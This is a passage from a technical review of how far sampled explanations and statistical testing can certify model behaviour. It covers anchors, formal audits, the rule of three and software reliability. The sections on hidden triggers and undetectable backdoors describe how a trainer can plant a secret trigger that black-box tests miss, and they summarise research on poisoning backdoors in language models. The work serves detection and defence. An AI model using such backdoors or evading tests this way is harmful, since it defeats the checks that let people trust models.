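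Conditional draws have the same weakness in a milder form. In the bank example, the job alone has a precision of 0.975 because most people with a job also have a steady income, though the model requires both. That is a good explanation for predicting the bank's decisions about similar applicants, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the model requires. The uniform precision of 0.5 would be more useful to them.

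Cooper and Amgoud also consider testing explanations only on the rows of a dataset. With m rows and n features, testing a set of features takes on the order of mn steps, and finding a set from which no feature can be removed takes on the order of mn². Both work for black-box models. In their example, a model with four yes-or-no features returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if features 3 and 4 are. The dataset has six rows, none of which has feature 1 equal to 1 and feature 2 equal to 0. The output is 1 in both rows where feature 1 equals 1, so feature 1 alone passes as an explanation. Its precision is only 5/8 when the other three features are drawn uniformly.

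If we draw 299 times from those two rows without a failure, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure probability with 95% confidence, but only for those two rows. To bound the failure probability for the population the rows came from, we have to count rows instead of draws. With 100 matching rows and no failures, the bound is about 3%, and it holds only if the rows are a random sample that played no part in choosing S.

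Explanations based on a dataset can also contradict each other. If a collection of animals has no platypus, "it feeds its young milk" can explain why a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" can explain why an eagle isn't. Both explanations apply to the platypus. Exact explanations over all possible inputs can't conflict this way.

Uniform sampling avoids these problems because it doesn't inherit gaps in the data. *ReasonX* (2026) acknowledges that it ignores correlations, but notes that accounting for them requires an extra dataset, which may have too few rows in the relevant region for a reliable estimate. Uniform draws can also separate features that nearly always occur together, which shows whether the model depends on one or both. If a set has a failure probability of exactly zero under uniform draws from finitely many inputs, it is also sufficient under every other distribution on those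 inputs. If the probability is small but not zero, it may be larger under another distribution.

### How an error in the distribution carries over

Let Q be the distribution from which we draw the free features, and P their real distribution, both conditional on the fixed values x_S. Let F be the set of completions that change the output. The failure probability is Q(F) in the test and P(F) in reality. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so it also limits the difference for F:

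$$|P(F)-Q(F)| \;\le\; \max_E |P(E)-Q(E)| \;=\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If a certificate bounds the sampled failure probability by ε = 0.001 and the distance is 0.02, the real failure probability is at most 0.021. The confidence stays the same, provided the 0.02 is certain.

This bound can't be improved without further assumptions. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) claims that no explanation simpler than the model stays faithful under every distribution, and its theorem concerns distributions that put extra weight on some region of inputs. For a sufficient set, the worst region is F. Suppose real completions are drawn from Q 98% of the time and from F the other 2%. The real failure probability is then 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.02098, which is exactly Q(F) (0.001) plus the distance between Q and the real distribution (0.01998).

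A different assumption gives a bound that multiplies instead of adding. If no event is more than M times as likely under P as under Q, this holds for F as well:

$$P(E) \le M\,Q(E)\ \text{ for every event } E \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(F) \le M\,Q(F)$$

With ε = 0.001 and M = 50, the ratio bound on the real failure probability is 0.05, which is weaker than the distance bound of 0.021. But more sampling improves the ratio bound much more. Reducing ε to 0.0001 takes about 30,000 clean draws instead of 3,000 at 95% confidence, and it lowers the ratio bound to 0.005 but the distance bound only to 0.0201. When the concern is rare failures, limiting the ratio is therefore much more useful than keeping the distance small.

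It is also a stronger requirement, because no finite M exists if something can happen in reality but never in the samples. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' word replacement always keeps the length of the sentence, so the samples never include longer sentences that contain the anchor's words. Sampling from data rows likewise misses any real combination that isn't in the data.

M and the distance can't be determined from the draws, because the draws all come from Q. Evidence about P has to come from real data or from knowledge of how the inputs arise, and must concern inputs that agree with x on S. A learned model may be accurate overall but inaccurate for those inputs. If its overall distance from reality is d and the explanation's real coverage is c, the conditional distance can be as large as d/c, since all the error may lie among the inputs the explanation covers. With a coverage of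 10%, guaranteeing a conditional distance of at most 0.02 requires an overall distance of at most 0.002.

M grows exponentially with the number of free features when draws are uniform. Suppose there are 20 free yes-or-no features that are independent in reality, and each takes its more common value 90% of the time. The most common combination is then 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, times as likely in reality as under uniform draws. At ε = 0.001, the ratio bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.05 at 95% confidence would require about 7.6 million draws without a failure.

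## How do sampled explanations fare when checked?

Anchors is easy to check because it returns a definite rule and an estimate of the rule's precision. Its inventors tested the rules on people, and other researchers have compared them with logical proofs, exact theory and counts of the rules' exceptions.

### Searching for counterexamples

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) checked whether anchors hold without exception. They trained boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, and translated each model into logical constraints. They then used Z3, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, to search for an input that meets the anchor's conditions but gets a different output. The search covers every combination of feature values, so if it finds no such input,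 the anchor's conditions guarantee the output.

They call an explanation *optimistic* if a counterexample exists, *pessimistic* if it is sufficient but contains an unnecessary feature, and *realistic* if it is sufficient and contains no unnecessary features.

Ignatiev and colleagues give a small example, a model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with four conditions, on hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, yet the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model doesn't use hair or teeth, so two of the four conditions have no effect on its output. The other two leave free five of the seven features that the model does use. If those five were independent yes-or-no features with even odds, only 3 of their 32 equally likely combinations would keep the output "reptile". The exactly sufficient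 set that Ignatiev and colleagues computed has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

The main experiment covered every distinct input in five datasets about people's incomes, loans, credit risk and reoffending. Each model had 50 trees per class, with at most three tests along any path through a tree.

| Dataset | Inputs | Anchors: optimistic | LIME: optimistic | Anchors: realistic | LIME: realistic | Features per anchor | Features in smallest exact set |
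|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *adult* | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 17.9% | 30.8% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| *lending* | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 97.0% | 75.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| *recidivism* | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| *compas* | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 13.9% | 7.5% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| *german* | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

LIME was optimistic less often than Anchors on four of the five datasets, but it had an advantage. LIME requires the number of features to be set in advance, and the researchers set it to the length of an exactly sufficient set. On *german*, that length averaged 9.0 features, about four times the length of an anchor.

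Many anchors were too short to be exactly sufficient. On *recidivism*, no input had an exactly sufficient set of fewer than four features, and anchors averaged 3.3 features. On *lending*, one or two features usually determine the output, and the anchors were nearly always right.

Checking an anchor took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, and Anchors itself took between 0.10 and 0.39. Ignatiev and colleagues could also repair an anchor that failed the check. They start with all the input's features and try to remove those outside the anchor first, to keep as much of the anchor as possible. This took less than half a second on four datasets and 8.3 seconds on *german*. For models of this size, a user can therefore get an exactly sufficient explanation quickly, though it will usually be longer than the anchor. Ignatiev and colleagues expect difficulty applying the method to larger models.

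### What a counterexample refutes

In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) presents these percentages as evidence that explainers without access to a model's internals mislead people by leaving out critical features. He concludes that nobody should use such explainers where trust matters, especially where a failure could be catastrophic.

The audit tests for exact sufficiency, but Anchors only requires a precision of at least τ. At τ = 0.95, a rule that fails for one input in 100 is a valid anchor, yet the audit classifies it as optimistic. The audit also does not distinguish a rule that fails for one input in a million from a rule that fails for half of all inputs.

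Ribeiro and colleagues invited the stricter reading by writing that, given an anchor, "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". Marques-Silva quotes this sentence but not the next one, which says that the prediction is "(almost) always the same".

He also concedes that the audit treats every combination of feature values as possible. A later study that took background knowledge into account gave less negative results on average. He still considers such explanations unlikely to earn trust, and cites a second audit, which measured how often anchors fail.

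### Counting the exceptions

The second audit, *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019), estimates precision, the property claimed for Anchors' explanations. The researchers trained binarized networks with about 25 neurons per layer on *adult*, *lending* and *recidivism*, and ran Anchors at τ = 0.95 on 300 random test inputs from each dataset. They then wrote the network and the anchor as one logical formula and used an approximate model counter to estimate the share of inputs meeting the anchor's conditions that get the same output as the explained input.

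The precision reported for Anchors averaged about 0.99 on all three datasets. The precision found by counting was lower by an average of 0.13 for *lending*, 0.25 for *recidivism* and 0.34 for *adult*. Anchors for *adult* therefore failed about 35% of the time, compared with the 1% implied by the reported precision.

The formal guarantee on these counts is weak. Narodytska and colleagues ran the counter at its default settings, which allow each count to be off by a factor of up to 1.8, and by more than that 20% of the time. Precision is a ratio of two counts, so it could be off by a factor of 1.8², or 3.24. A measured precision of 0.65 could then mean a true precision anywhere from 0.20 to 1. The researchers rely instead on the counter's typical error in practice, which was 3.7%. With errors of that size, the true precision could be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.70, still far below 0.99.

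Counting tools for such networks have since improved. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a counter that handles the networks' constraints directly, without first expanding them into a much longer formula. The counter also produces a certificate that a separate program can check. Someone could use a tool like this to repeat the audit with tighter tolerances.

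### Did the audit use the same distribution as Anchors?

The audit's formula gives equal weight to every valid combination of feature values, which amounts to drawing them uniformly. Anchors, when explaining tables, takes the free values from rows of real data. The audit's ratio equals the precision defined by Ribeiro and colleagues only if the perturbation distribution is uniform, although Narodytska and colleagues write that the two are exactly the same.

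Sampling error can't explain a gap of this size. If an anchor kept the output for only 65% of the samples that Anchors draws, the chance of it doing so in 95 or more out of 100 draws would be below one in 100 billion. The Anchors search corrects only loosely for repeated checking, so it might report a precision of 0.95 when the true value is 0.93, but not 0.99 when the true value is 0.65. Unless the software has a fault, most of the gap must come from the change of distribution.

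The audit's second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers recounted, including only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the free features. The average gap on *adult* fell from 0.34 to 0.20, although the anchors and the network were the same. It also fell from 0.13 to 0.08 on *lending* and from 0.25 to 0.21 on *recidivism*.

Even in this neighborhood, most inputs are not very close to the original. With eight free features that can each take five values, 82% of the inputs differ from the original in four features, the maximum allowed, because there are many more ways to change four features than one or two.

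Ribeiro and colleagues had run their own check on real data. They built anchors for inputs in a validation set, applied them to a separate test set, and counted how often the model's output matched the anchor's prediction on the rows the anchor covered. The table compares the results for their neural networks with the audit's by subtracting the average gaps from 0.99. The comparison is only rough because the two studies used different networks.

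| Dataset | Reported by Anchors in the audit | Counted over all inputs | Counted near the input | Real test rows, Ribeiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *adult* | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.956 |
| *lending* | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.967 |
| *recidivism* | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.934 |

On real rows, anchors came close to the precision threshold of 0.95. Two of the nine averages that Ribeiro and colleagues report are below it, at 0.948 and 0.934, so some individual anchors must have fallen short. Their claim that anchors met the threshold for all datasets and models is therefore slightly overstated.

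Uniform counting may be so much harsher because it includes unrealistic inputs. In the *adult* data, for example, marital status, sex and "relationship" (which includes the value "husband") are separate features, so uniform draws can produce an unmarried woman listed as a husband. A network's output on such inputs is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

A user could run this kind of audit without a model counter. Narodytska and colleagues note that plain sampling would have measured precision efficiently over unrestricted inputs, and that they used a counter so their method would also work with complicated restrictions. Two of these researchers, Meel and Marques-Silva, later used sampling in the deletion method they developed with Izza.

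### What theory predicts for text

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, analyzed Anchors on text classifiers simple enough that they knew in advance which words mattered. They found that, by default, the official software has a ½ probability of replacing each free word with a placeholder for an unknown word, whereas the original Anchors paper describes replacing free words with similar ones. For the classifiers they studied, which score a text by how often each word occurs in it, using the placeholder is the same as deleting the word.

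The analysis concerns an idealized version of Anchors that examines every possible anchor. This version finds the shortest anchors that reach the threshold and keeps the most precise of them. On short restaurant reviews, the real software returned much the same words as the idealized version.

The results for linear classifiers are reassuring. The idealized version picks only words that favor the output, starting with those that have the largest weight (the classifier's coefficient multiplied by a measure of the word's rarity). To test this on the real software, Lopardo and colleagues compared the words in each anchor with the same number of top-weighted words, dividing the number of words common to both lists by the number of distinct words across them. The average was only 0.32 over all positive film reviews, but 0.59 over those classified with less than 75% confidence. For restaurant reviews,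 the figures were 0.69 and 0.82. The overlap is smaller for confident predictions because the software chooses randomly among qualifying anchors.

Another result is more troubling. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", Anchors returns both words, as it should. Now suppose that "very" occurs m times in the review and the anchor fixes only "good". The output changes only if the sampling removes every "very", so

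$$\mathrm{prec}(\{\text{good}\}) = 1 - 2^{-m}$$

At m = 4 the precision is 0.9375, below the threshold of 0.95. At m = 5 it is 0.969, so "good" alone qualifies and "very" disappears from the explanation. Lopardo and colleagues ran the real software 100 times on such reviews and saw this happen, with some variation between runs.

The certificate in this case is correct, because the anchor "good" has a precision of 0.969 under the software's own perturbation distribution. But a reader who applies the anchor to new reviews that contain "good" and not "very" will be wrong every time.

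The real software can also make the opposite error and return an anchor containing a word that the model ignores. Lopardo and colleagues gave a classifier a coefficient of zero for the word "indie" and explained one review 100 times. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors, though none of these four was very common. The idealized version can't make this error, because fixing an ignored word doesn't change the precision, so the anchor without it also qualifies and is shorter. Lopardo and colleagues suspect the search procedure, which is plausible because the search accepts near-ties and never removes a word from a rule.

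### What people conclude from an anchor

A precise rule is of little use if people misapply it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well people apply such rules by asking 26 students, who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, to predict what a model would do with inputs the students had not seen. Two of the tasks used the *adult* and *recidivism* data, and two used a model that answers questions about an image.

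For the data tables, each student looked at ten of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for ten random test cases. The student predicted ten more cases after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. A student who saw anchors for one dataset saw LIME explanations for the other. For each image, students predicted the answers to 20 questions before seeing explanations and 20 afterwards.

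Students were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". *Human precision* is the share of their answers, excluding "I don't know", that were correct. The table shows the results with no explanation, after one LIME explanation and after one anchor, in that order.

| Task | Human precision (%) | Questions answered (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
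| *adult* | 54.8 / 68.3 / 100 | 79.6 / 89.2 / 43.1 | 29.8 / 28.5 / 13.0 |
| *recidivism* | 83.1 / 98.1 / 97.8 | 63.5 / 55.4 / 24.6 | 35.7 / 24.6 / 14.4 |
| First image | 61.5 / 57.5 / 93.0 | 39.8 / 71.5 / 31.9 | 18.7 / 8.6 / 5.4 |
| Second image | 68.4 / 76.3 / 98.9 | 30.8 / 54.2 / 27.3 | 13.9 / 11.1 / 3.7 |

Anchors mainly helped the students recognize when to say "I don't know". On *adult*, students with one anchor answered about 43% of all questions correctly, the same as students with no explanation. The students with an anchor gave no wrong answers, while those with no explanation answered about 36% of the questions wrong. Students with LIME got more questions right (about 61%) but got about 28% wrong. On the first image, students were much more willing to answer with LIME than they had been with no explanation, but slightly less accurate.

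Anchors did not outperform LIME in every case. On *recidivism*, students were as precise with one LIME explanation as with one anchor, and they answered more than twice as many questions with LIME. After a second anchor on *adult*, students answered 62% of the questions, but their precision fell to 87.4%, slightly below the 89.9% with two LIME explanations. Still, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought anchors would make them more precise.

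Students may also have relied on more than the rule. After seeing one anchor on *adult*, they answered 43% of the questions, but the average anchor in Ribeiro and colleagues' test-set experiment covered only 8% to 11% of the rows, depending on the model. Unless the user study's anchors were unusually broad, students must have answered many questions that the anchor did not cover, perhaps by using the predictions they had already seen.

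The perfect score on *adult* also rests on few answers, about 56 if half of the students saw anchors for that dataset. By the zero-failure formula, 56 correct answers out of 56 are compatible with an error rate of up to 5.2% at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger because each student gave several answers. The questions were random test cases, so students would seldom have met an exception to a 95% rule. The study therefore does not show whether people remember that an anchor has exceptions or come to treat it as the guarantee that Ignatiev and colleagues tested for.

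## How rare a failure can plain sampling rule out?

A failure probability of 1% may not matter in an explanation that gives the gist of a loan decision. Someone worried about a dangerous output may have to rule out failures that occur once in a million inputs or less often, which takes far more draws.

### The rule of three

After N clean draws, the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

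$$p \;\approx\; \frac{3}{N}$$

This rule of thumb is known as the *rule of three*. The 3 is for 95% confidence, and it becomes 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, and the table follows the same arithmetic. For the strictest class of emergency systems, which act only when something else goes wrong, it lists 300,000 failure-free demands, enough to rule out failure probabilities above one in 100,000 at 95% confidence.

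For illustration, the table below assumes that a small classifier answers 10,000 queries a second and that a language model answers ten a second at a tenth of a cent per query.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean draws at 95% confidence | Time, small classifier | Time, language model | Cost, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 0.03 seconds | 30 seconds | $0.30 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 3 seconds | 50 minutes | $30 |
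| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 5 minutes | 3.5 days | $3,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 3.5 days | 9.5 years | $3 million |

Running many copies of the language model at once would shorten the time but not reduce the total computation. Hoeffding's inequality would be impractical here, since it requires 1.8 trillion draws for a margin of 10⁻⁶.

As in the smaller tests, a model has to be much better than the bound to pass reliably. To have a 95% chance of no failures in three million draws, it needs a failure probability p of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

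### A hidden trigger

For example, a model might have 40 yes-or-no features, and an explanation S might fix five of them. Every input that agrees with x on S gets the same output as x, unless 20 of the 35 free features take one specific combination of values, called a trigger. A uniformly drawn completion contains the trigger with probability p = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The other 15 free features can take any values, so 32,768 of the roughly 34 billion possible completions change the output.

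At ε = δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 draws. The probability that at least one of them contains the trigger is about 0.0007. Finding the trigger with 95% probability takes about 3.1 million draws. If all 738 draws are clean, the zero-failure bound gives p ≤ 0.4%, which is true but far too weak to exclude the trigger.

The one-in-a-million failure probability applies only to uniform draws. If someone who knows the trigger sends it on purpose, the failure probability in use can be 1. In that case M, the ratio of real to sampled probabilities introduced earlier for errors in the distribution, is about a million.

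Now suppose the trigger also needs a "no" on feature 1, which S fixes at "yes". No input that agrees with x on S can contain the trigger, so p is zero. Sampling will never produce a failure, and a verifier could prove that S is exactly sufficient. Both results are correct, but neither reveals anything about the trigger, because every input that contains it lies outside the one in 32 possible inputs that agree with x on S.

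Any exactly sufficient set that explains a normal output must conflict with the trigger. Otherwise, some completion of the set would contain the trigger and change the output, so the set would not be sufficient.

The *search* for an exact explanation can still expose the trigger. When a deletion algorithm with an exact verifier tries to free feature 1, the verifier returns a counterexample containing the trigger. A deletion algorithm that relies on sampling would almost certainly find no failure at this step, since p is only 2⁻²¹, and would drop feature 1 from the explanation.

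### What no black-box test can do

A cleverer analysis of the same random draws would not help. Let f be a model without a trigger, and let g differ from f only on a set of inputs with total probability p. With probability (1 − p)^N, none of the N draws falls in that set. The tester then sees identical outputs from both models and has to reach the same verdict on both, so

$$\Pr[\text{accept } g] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{accept } f] - \big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$$

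If the test always accepts f, it accepts g with probability at least (1 − p)^N. Keeping the probability of accepting g to 5% takes about 3/p draws, so no test that always accepts a clean model can improve on the rule of three. A test that may wrongly reject f 5% of the time still needs about 2.3/p draws.

Choosing the inputs deliberately helps only a little. Suppose the trigger is a pattern of k bits, all patterns are equally likely, and the output changes only if every bit matches. Until a query hits the pattern, every answer is the same as the clean model's, so the tester learns only that the patterns already tried are wrong. Each query tries one pattern, so N queries find the trigger with probability at most N/2^k, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers.

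For k = 20, a 95% chance of success takes at least 996,148 queries, about a third as many as with random draws. For k = 64, making a million queries a second for a year would give a less than two-in-a-million chance of success.

This limit applies only when the output doesn't reveal partial matches. If the model also returned a score that rose slightly with each matching value, a tester could find the 20-value trigger in 36 queries by changing the 35 free features one at a time. Targeted sampling depends on such signals. *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation* (Yang, 2026) lists better sampling of rare events as work in progress, because plain random sampling performs poorly on them.

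### Undetectable backdoors

A trigger planted deliberately is called a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The bank's tests on held-out data miss the backdoor because such altered applications almost never occur in that data.

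Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor of this kind to any classifier. Without the key, no efficient tester who can only query the models can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

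Their results for testers who can read the model's weights and training data cover only two training methods, random Fourier features and a type of network with one hidden layer. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. No efficient tester can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, as long as certain mathematical problems are hard. For random Fourier features, these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the network, the problem is finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph.

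Suppose an explanation of an ordinary denial fixes the applicant's income and debts but leaves the requested amount free. If changing the amount can trigger the backdoor, the explanation is not exactly sufficient. Sampling will still correctly certify that its failure probability is very low. The same problem affects tests of robustness. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a classifier can be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one even if every input has a nearby input with a different output.

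They therefore discuss defenses that do not require detection. For example, the bank could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company ran the training algorithm correctly. This works if the company provides only computing power, but is much harder to arrange if the bank also relies on the company's expertise.

Some backdoors cannot be protected cryptographically. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of some of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with equally many labeled examples can train a working trigger detector the same way. The attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct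 every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko stresses that the result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists. In the original 40-feature example, ten random inputs containing the trigger would be enough to identify all 20 values about 96% of the time, since any of the other features would rarely have the same value in all ten. A tester without such inputs still needs about 3.1 million random draws for a 95% chance of finding one.

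### How rare is rare enough?

The acceptable failure probability depends on how often people will use the model and how bad each failure would be. If 2,995 draws produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability p is at most 0.001. At p = 0.001, a million uses would still produce about 1,000 failures on average, which might be tolerable for film recommendations but not for a system that controls an aircraft.

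To limit the expected number of failures in a million uses to one, p has to be at most 10⁻⁶. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes about three million clean draws. Even then, the chance of at least one failure in those million uses could be as high as 63%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a p of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which takes about 58 million clean draws to establish. In general, establishing a 95% chance of no failures, with 95% confidence, takes about 58 clean draws for every future use.

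Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a Bayesian version of this calculation. If the observer starts with no real knowledge of the failure rate, and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for some number of hours without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after 2,995 draws without a failure, there is only a 0.3% chance that the next million draws will also have none.

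Heavy use also explains some requirements that look extreme. Civil aviation requires critical systems to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates about 100 million hours. At the permitted rate, the chance that a given critical system fails catastrophically at least once in that time is about 10%. An aircraft has many such systems, so Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the requirement unreasonable, but they worry that nobody can show in advance that complex software meets it.

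### The case against testing for ultra-high reliability

Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar argument in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it fails once in ten billion hours on average. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the software processes ten inputs a second, its failure probability per input has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

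They then examine two possible shortcuts. One is to project how the failure rate will fall as programmers fix more bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Without independence, testers have to measure the rate of joint failures directly,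 which takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails equally rarely.

Littlewood and Strigini add that debugging has diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In their data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate. They also cite a study of large systems that found about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

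Prior knowledge could make up for missing tests, but it would have to be very strong. Someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe that the system meets the target before the test begins. A good record on earlier projects is not enough. If we knew nothing about a development method beforehand and it has since succeeded ten times out of ten, the probability that it succeeds again is 11/12, or about 92%.

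Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected test time is over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1.3 years if it receives one a day, and 16 days if it receives one a month. They set this case aside because few real-time control systems work that way.

Many classifiers can be queried much faster in testing than they are used in practice. A bank's model may make a few hundred decisions a day, but a tester can query it thousands of times a second. Ruling out failure probabilities above 10⁻⁹ per decision would take 3.5 days for the small classifier in the table. The perturbation distribution is then the main source of doubt, because even three billion draws without a failure provide little evidence about inputs that the distribution almost never produces.

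### Replies

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument after about 20 years. Some readers had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. They objected that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made much larger tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to the testing equipment and to the *oracle*, the person or program that decides whether each output is correct.

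For a sufficient feature set, the oracle only has to compare each output with f(x), but deciding whether a language model's answer is dangerous is harder. If the oracle randomly misses half of all failures, the rule of three's bound rises from 3/N to 6/N. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that engineers who merely follow a standard when they could quantify reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

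Daniels and Tudor object that the formulas assume every run has the same chance of failure, whereas most software stores information between runs. A program with a counter that overflows at 65,536 can work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. A program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. Just before that failure, the rule of three would have put its failure rate below one in 11,000 hours.

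Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples violate the conditions under which anyone should use the model. That is correct, but it leaves open how often real software satisfies them. Daniels and Tudor accept that a simple program without memory might satisfy them. A classifier that treats each input separately is such a program, and a tester who draws the free features independently meets the conditions by design. The objection is much more serious for an AI system that remembers earlier conversations or can look up the date.

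Daniels and Tudor also point to aviation's safety record. The aviation software standard, DO-178B, prescribes development practices but sets no numerical failure rate. They report that in nearly 30 years, no passenger jet was lost because software developed to this standard failed to meet its specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its specification, but the specification was unsafe.

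This is impressive evidence, but it took decades to collect. The authors count 27,012 commercial jets in service. Even if each had flown 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, which is an overestimate, the rule of three would give a bound of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The record also averages over many different programs. The evidence fits Littlewood and Strigini's claim that such reliability becomes known only after a great deal of use.

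Another line of work looks for better ways to use prior beliefs. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks an assessor for only a few beliefs and then assumes the least favorable prior that is consistent with them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a nuclear protection system so simple that an assessor is 70% confident it has no faults at all. The question is whether its failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. If the tests are independent, the least favorable prior puts the other 30% just above that limit. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence is then

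$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3\,(1-10^{-4})^n}$$

This reaches 95% after about 21,000 tests, compared with about 30,000 for the zero-failure bound. The saving comes entirely from the initial 70%, which needs its own justification. If the assessor also doubts that the tests are independent, confidence still rises with more tests but levels off below 100%.

Doubts about independence can lower confidence more when the assessor assigns no probability to the system never failing. In examples from *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), conservative confidence first rises with the number of failure-free tests, then falls toward zero. A plausible reason is that a very long record without failures is evidence that the tests are repeating one another. Random draws of the free features avoid this problem, but records of real use may not.

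Self-driving cars raise the same problem, because much of the evidence can come only from driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which operators start with limited use and expand it in stages as failure-free experience accumulates. The stages would have to be small if they relied on experience alone. After a million failure-free hours, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 95% chance of getting through only about the next 53,000 hours without a failure.

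## Can targeted sampling or extrapolation reach rarer failures?

With plain sampling, ruling out a failure probability above one in a billion takes about three billion draws without a failure. Several other methods give information about failures this rare with far fewer model calls, but they rely on assumptions that plain sampling doesn't need.

Their results also differ in kind. A guaranteed bound holds at its stated confidence whatever the model does. An estimate is a best guess at the failure probability under a given distribution, and it can be badly wrong if its assumption fails. A forecast extends a fitted curve to an untested scale.

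| Method | Extra assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | None | Guaranteed bound |
| Importance sampling | The tester knows roughly where the failures are | Estimate |
| Multilevel splitting | A score rises steadily toward failure | Estimate |
| Adaptive search | Bad inputs lie near other bad inputs | A failing input, if the search finds one |
| Activation extrapolation | The model's internal signals follow a simple statistical pattern | Estimate |
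| Extreme-value forecasting | The tail of a distribution continues along a fitted line | Forecast |

### Importance sampling

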